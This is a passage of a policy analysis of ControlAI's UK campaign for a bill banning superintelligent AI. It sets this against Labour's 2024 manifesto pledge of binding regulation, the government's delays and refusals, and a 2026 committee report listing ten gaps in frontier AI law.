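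Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects to the American bill on similar grounds. It argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. This objection applies less to the British definition, which requires a danger to the state as well as better-than-human thinking. But "circumvent" is a lower bar than "neutralise", and the rules on precursors cover work that AI companies already do. ControlAI could reply that a ban which applied only once a system could overpower the government would come too late. That is a good reply, but it means the bill would restrict many systems that are not superintelligent, and nobody can yet say how many of them would have led to one that is.

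### The ban and its penalties

It would be a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop superintelligent AI in the UK, or to deploy or operate it. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would have to order the destruction of the model and the equipment used to make it, except for anything needed as evidence. The same penalties would apply to work on automated AI research.

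People accused of intentionally developing superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind", including the benefits that supporters praise in sentence 2. ControlAI does include some protection for ordinary research, because ministers would have to explain to Parliament, before prescribing precautions for AI developers, why these were no stricter than the danger required.

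The bill's offences would apply only in the UK, so a company that trained a superintelligent system wholly in California would commit no crime under it. Section 32 would therefore require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and ways to press other countries to join. The Home Secretary would also have to convene or co-convene an international meeting at least twice a year. ControlAI gave these duties to the Home Office, which handles policing and domestic security, in keeping with the claim that superintelligence is a security problem.

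### What happened to the bill

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Three days later, on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back it. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, Lord Butler, who once headed the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. They also asked Burnham to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to build a "coalition of the willing" against what they called, in the language of sentence 3, a national and international security threat.

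The government refused to support the bill, calling it the wrong approach, but did not reject the security argument entirely. On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

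MPs were due to debate the bill's principles at its second reading on 13 November. It is unclear whether they did.

On 30 November, Burnham urged countries to agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*). But his government had declined to support the bill under which anyone in Britain who deliberately worked on AI of that kind could go to prison for life.

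## Binding regulation and Labour's 2024 promise

The campaign statement makes its only request in sentence 4. ControlAI took the request's key phrase, "binding regulation", from a sentence in Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) quotes. Labour did not mention superintelligence there, and ControlAI changed most of the words around the phrase.

| | Labour's manifesto | Sentence 4 |
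|---|---|---|
| Who promised | Labour | The UK ("its promise") |
| Aim | "the safe development and use of AI models" | To "secure the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI" |
| Means | "binding regulation", plus a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | "binding regulation" |
| Target | "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" | "the most powerful AI systems" |

Labour promised rules for companies, while ControlAI's wording applies to systems. A government can require a company to report its plans before it trains a model, when there is no system to regulate yet. Rules for systems could cover a small firm that downloads a powerful model someone else built. Labour's reference to a "handful" of companies also implied that the rest of the industry had little to fear, although Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that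 Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant.

ControlAI also left out "development and use", which is surprising because its whole campaign is about development. Ministers now tend to reply that regulators already deal with AI where people use it. That reply clearly falls short of the manifesto, but less clearly of sentence 4, where only the verb "introduce" implies that existing rules are not enough.

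Strictly speaking, Labour made the promise, not the country. The best defence of "its" is that the new government repeated the pledge in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass. Labour MPs can ask for their own policy, as Alex Sobel did when he wrote of "our Manifesto" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Conservatives would look odd demanding that Labour carry out a manifesto they fought an election against, so it is useful to ControlAI that the wording lets them ask the country to keep its promise instead.

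Opponents who are not on ControlAI's list have used the pledge in this way. In the Lords debate of 8 January 2026, the Conservative Lord Colgrain complained that the government had promised binding rules on the most powerful models and then stalled (transcript on Parallel Parliament). He objected that companies did not know what to prepare for. Baroness Cass, a supporter who belongs to no party, cited the same manifesto commitment because she feared superintelligence.

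### What Labour said it would do

During the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow science secretary, said that Labour would "urgently" regulate the small group of companies building the most powerful models, according to Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023). These companies would have to report any plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, test them for safety under independent oversight, and keep their information secure.

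The dangers Kyle listed were misinformation, damage to elections and help for terrorists who want to build weapons. Fairly ordinary AI can cause the first two, and the third requires a person who intends harm. It was a Conservative minister, Michelle Donelan, who said at the time of the summit that "loss of control" over AI worried her most. ControlAI is therefore holding Labour to a pledge that the party made for different reasons from ControlAI's.

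*Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, reports that by February 2024 Kyle was proposing a statutory code that would require companies to share their test data with the government. According to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, Labour planned to make sure that companies followed the voluntary codes they had already accepted, not to disrupt those codes.

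A law like this would fully satisfy sentence 4. It would also let a company build superintelligence if the company told the government first, ran the tests and guarded its secrets, because none of these duties would let a minister stop the project.

### Delay under Starmer

In the King's Speech, Keir Starmer's new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The press had expected an AI bill, but Deniston and colleagues found none among the bills announced and no details of the requirements in the briefing notes. The words "seek to" and "appropriate" also left the government plenty of room to delay.

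The government used that leeway to delay legislation. In December 2025 the technology department told Friedman that AI was "already regulated in the UK". Sobel, a Labour MP, blamed the delay on "competing priorities". In the Lords on 29 January 2026, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft law (Hansard (2026)). Colgrain had understood that legislation was due in that session of Parliament, but the session ended without it.

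Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied on 29 January, said that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI because they understood their own sectors. This approach is reasonable for a hospital diagnostic tool, because the medicines regulator already knows what makes a product safe. It works much less well for a general-purpose model during training, when nobody has used it yet and no sector regulator is responsible for it. Clement-Jones said that regulators could not control, sector by sector, the use of something more intelligent than they were.

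Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable, but wanted the government to consult on a legal duty for companies to open their models to AISI. Lloyd would not speculate about further legislation.

### The Burnham government's answers

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet, but the policy changed little. When Lord Goldsmith asked about international rules for superintelligence, the answer on 28 September repeated Lloyd's line about a "context-based regulatory approach" almost word for word (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

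At about the same time, Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

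Lawyers disagreed. John Buyers of the firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can lawfully train a model on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the case against Stability AI in which the photo agency Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

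Copyright law is the wrong way to restrict superintelligence, because it protects authors and photographers, and a company rich enough to pay them all could still build whatever it liked. The shortage of data centres doesn't prohibit development either, and the government is trying to end it. In January, Lloyd listed five "AI growth zones" and faster construction of data centres among the government's achievements.

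Narayan was more open to legislation in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to the transcript, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created the first factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect children had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He meant that the state needs expertise as well as laws. That is true, but unlike the factory inspectors, AISI's experts have no law to enforce.

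### The clause in the cyber security bill

A few days later the government proposed something closer to the pledge, adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to amend with NC12. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and make them run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refuse.

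The powers would apply through the companies that run essential services. If an energy firm or data centre relied on an AI model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. As described, the clause would cover foreign developers, which matters because Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. It would probably not cover a model still in training that no British service used, and NC12 had a similar weakness.

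Smith opposes the clause, partly because the government introduced it so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. This criticism is fair whether or not one supports the clause, because the power would cover a whole industry. The bill had not become law when Burnham discussed it with senior MPs on 30 November. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he said the bill could be used to add requirements but did not deal with every issue AI raised.

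### Ten gaps

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most thorough official assessment of the law so far. The committee found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". Seven of its 11 members are Labour MPs. Only one member, Chris Bloore, was on ControlAI's list in May, so the finding cannot be attributed to the campaign's supporters.

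The committee found ten gaps:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and risks
2. no legal power for the state to examine models
3. no independent check on companies' safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no duty to report incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
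8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download
9. poor routes to compensation
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Before the election, Kyle had promised to deal with much of this list. Independent oversight of safety tests would have closed the third gap, and compulsory sharing of test data would have partly closed the second and fifth. AISI still depends on companies' cooperation, which does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release or that anyone acts when it disagrees with the developer about safety.

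The committee suggested that Britain may need a combination of targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. This list does not include a ban on superintelligence. If the government closed all ten gaps, it would do far more than sentence 4 requires, but it would not introduce the ban ControlAI wants.

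### Reynolds rejects a frontier AI law

Burnham told the same meeting of senior MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. He hopes the G20, a group of major economies, will agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The compact's proposed aims include more openness from developers, incident reporting and independent evaluation of risks. So the government now wants an international agreement to cover some of what Labour had promised to require by British law. The government has no timetable for a bill.

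On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Until then ministers had mostly said that legislation was unnecessary or had to wait. Reynolds went further and opposed the substance of the pledge, since compulsory testing was one of the three things Kyle had said it meant.

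His main reason was that companies might stop offering their best models in Britain. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, in an interview covered in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain had a new regulator. British hospitals, banks and cyber defenders would suffer if they had to use worse tools than their rivals or attackers.

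Judging by the available figures, binding regulation would probably reduce Britain's access to AI models modestly. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The EU has a broad AI law and Britain has no frontier AI law, so the gap of four percentage points is a rough guide to the effect of regulation. It is only rough because other laws and business decisions also affect releases, and companies might be quicker to abandon Britain than the much larger EU market. But Britain can lose access without passing any law, as it did when the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June.

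Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about sales, but Reynolds has a stronger case on development, since most of it happens abroad.

Reynolds's position is in some tension with the October clause, which would let the government order tests. The two are compatible if ministers want a power to use in particular cases rather than a duty that applies to every release. Companies would then face binding rules only when a minister chose to impose them.

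By early December 2026, Labour had kept part of its manifesto promise on AI. Narayan says he banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, which delivers most of the promise on deepfakes. Labour had not kept the promise on powerful models, the only part that ControlAI quotes. The October clause would partly fulfil that promise if Parliament passed it and ministers used it. Labour still has time, since the next general election does not have to take place until 2029.

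### Regulation or a ban

"Binding" rules out relying on companies' goodwill, but it does not specify what the rules should contain. Binding regulation could be a licence requirement for training large models, compulsory tests, a regulator with power to fine companies, or a short law requiring companies to report accidents. A ban on superintelligence would also count, although people who want something banned do not usually ask the government to regulate it.

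Supporters have read the phrase in several of these ways. In December 2025 and January 2026, four supporters set out what they wanted.

| Supporter | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Alex Sobel (Labour) | A law against pursuing superintelligence, with AISI as the regulator |
| Lord Goldsmith (Conservative) | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until people know how to control it |
| Viscount Camrose (Conservative) | Binding global rules, with tests, "tripwires" for very powerful models and off switches |
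| Baroness Kidron (no party) | More autonomy and power for AISI |

Sobel's article shows how broadly the phrase can be interpreted. After quoting the manifesto, he proposed an AI bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, then quoted sentence 4 to show that others shared his concern. The manifesto and sentence 4 are both compatible with such a ban, but neither requires one, and Sobel ended by calling for regulation "whatever shape it takes".

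In December 2025 Goldsmith complained that governments were miles behind the companies, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The following month, he urged the government to join the "numerous UK parliamentarians" who had called for a prohibition. Some parliamentarians had called for one, but those who had signed only the campaign statement had not.

Camrose seems to want something different. He has called for powerful models to have off switches, according to City AM, which makes sense only if companies will build such models and the switches work. In January he said that national approaches alone would fail, because the hardware, software, data and skills behind AI are spread around the world (Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026)). He made the same point about superintelligence later that month (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile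 with a literal reading of sentence 4, under which British regulation would be enough to secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Camrose presumably signed the statement as a first step.

For now, someone can support both a ban on superintelligence and compulsory tests for other powerful models. The difference between the two positions would matter if the government offered the tests without the ban. Kidron might welcome the offer, while Goldsmith would have to decide whether it was progress or an excuse to go no further.

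### What ControlAI asks for elsewhere

ControlAI is much less vague outside the UK campaign statement. In the German version, it defines superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. It demands that Canada (a name left over from the Canadian text) negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit their development. The text does not mention binding regulation. In Canada, ControlAI has started a campaign for a prohibition, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*.

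ControlAI also offers British voters a tool for writing to their MPs to call for a law prohibiting superintelligence. An MP who signs the statement on regulation might therefore later receive letters, sent through ControlAI, asking for a ban.

### For and against a broad request

The best reason for a broad request is that most parliamentarians can judge whether companies should regulate themselves but are in no position to choose between a licensing system and a statutory duty of care. Ministers usually work out a law's details through consultation, and a committee needed months of evidence to identify ten gaps. A statement that named one remedy in early 2025 might have looked outdated by the end of 2026.

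A broad request can also attract people who reject a ban. Tarassenko has not signed the campaign statement and thinks a moratorium would fail, but he wants the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI, with compulsory safety testing as one option. He could probably accept sentence 4, though he could not accept the German text.

The objection is that supporters then appear to back policies they never endorsed. In January, Clement-Jones told peers that more than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign, then immediately turned to its proposals, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and licences for advanced AI. Everything he said was accurate, but a listener would naturally conclude that all those parliamentarians wanted the ban and the licences.

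The vague wording also helps the government. If Parliament passes the October clause, ministers can say they have introduced binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems, and supporters will disagree about whether to accept it. ControlAI could reduce both problems by publishing a list of supporters who also favour a ban. The September letter backing Sobel's bill already provides many of the names.
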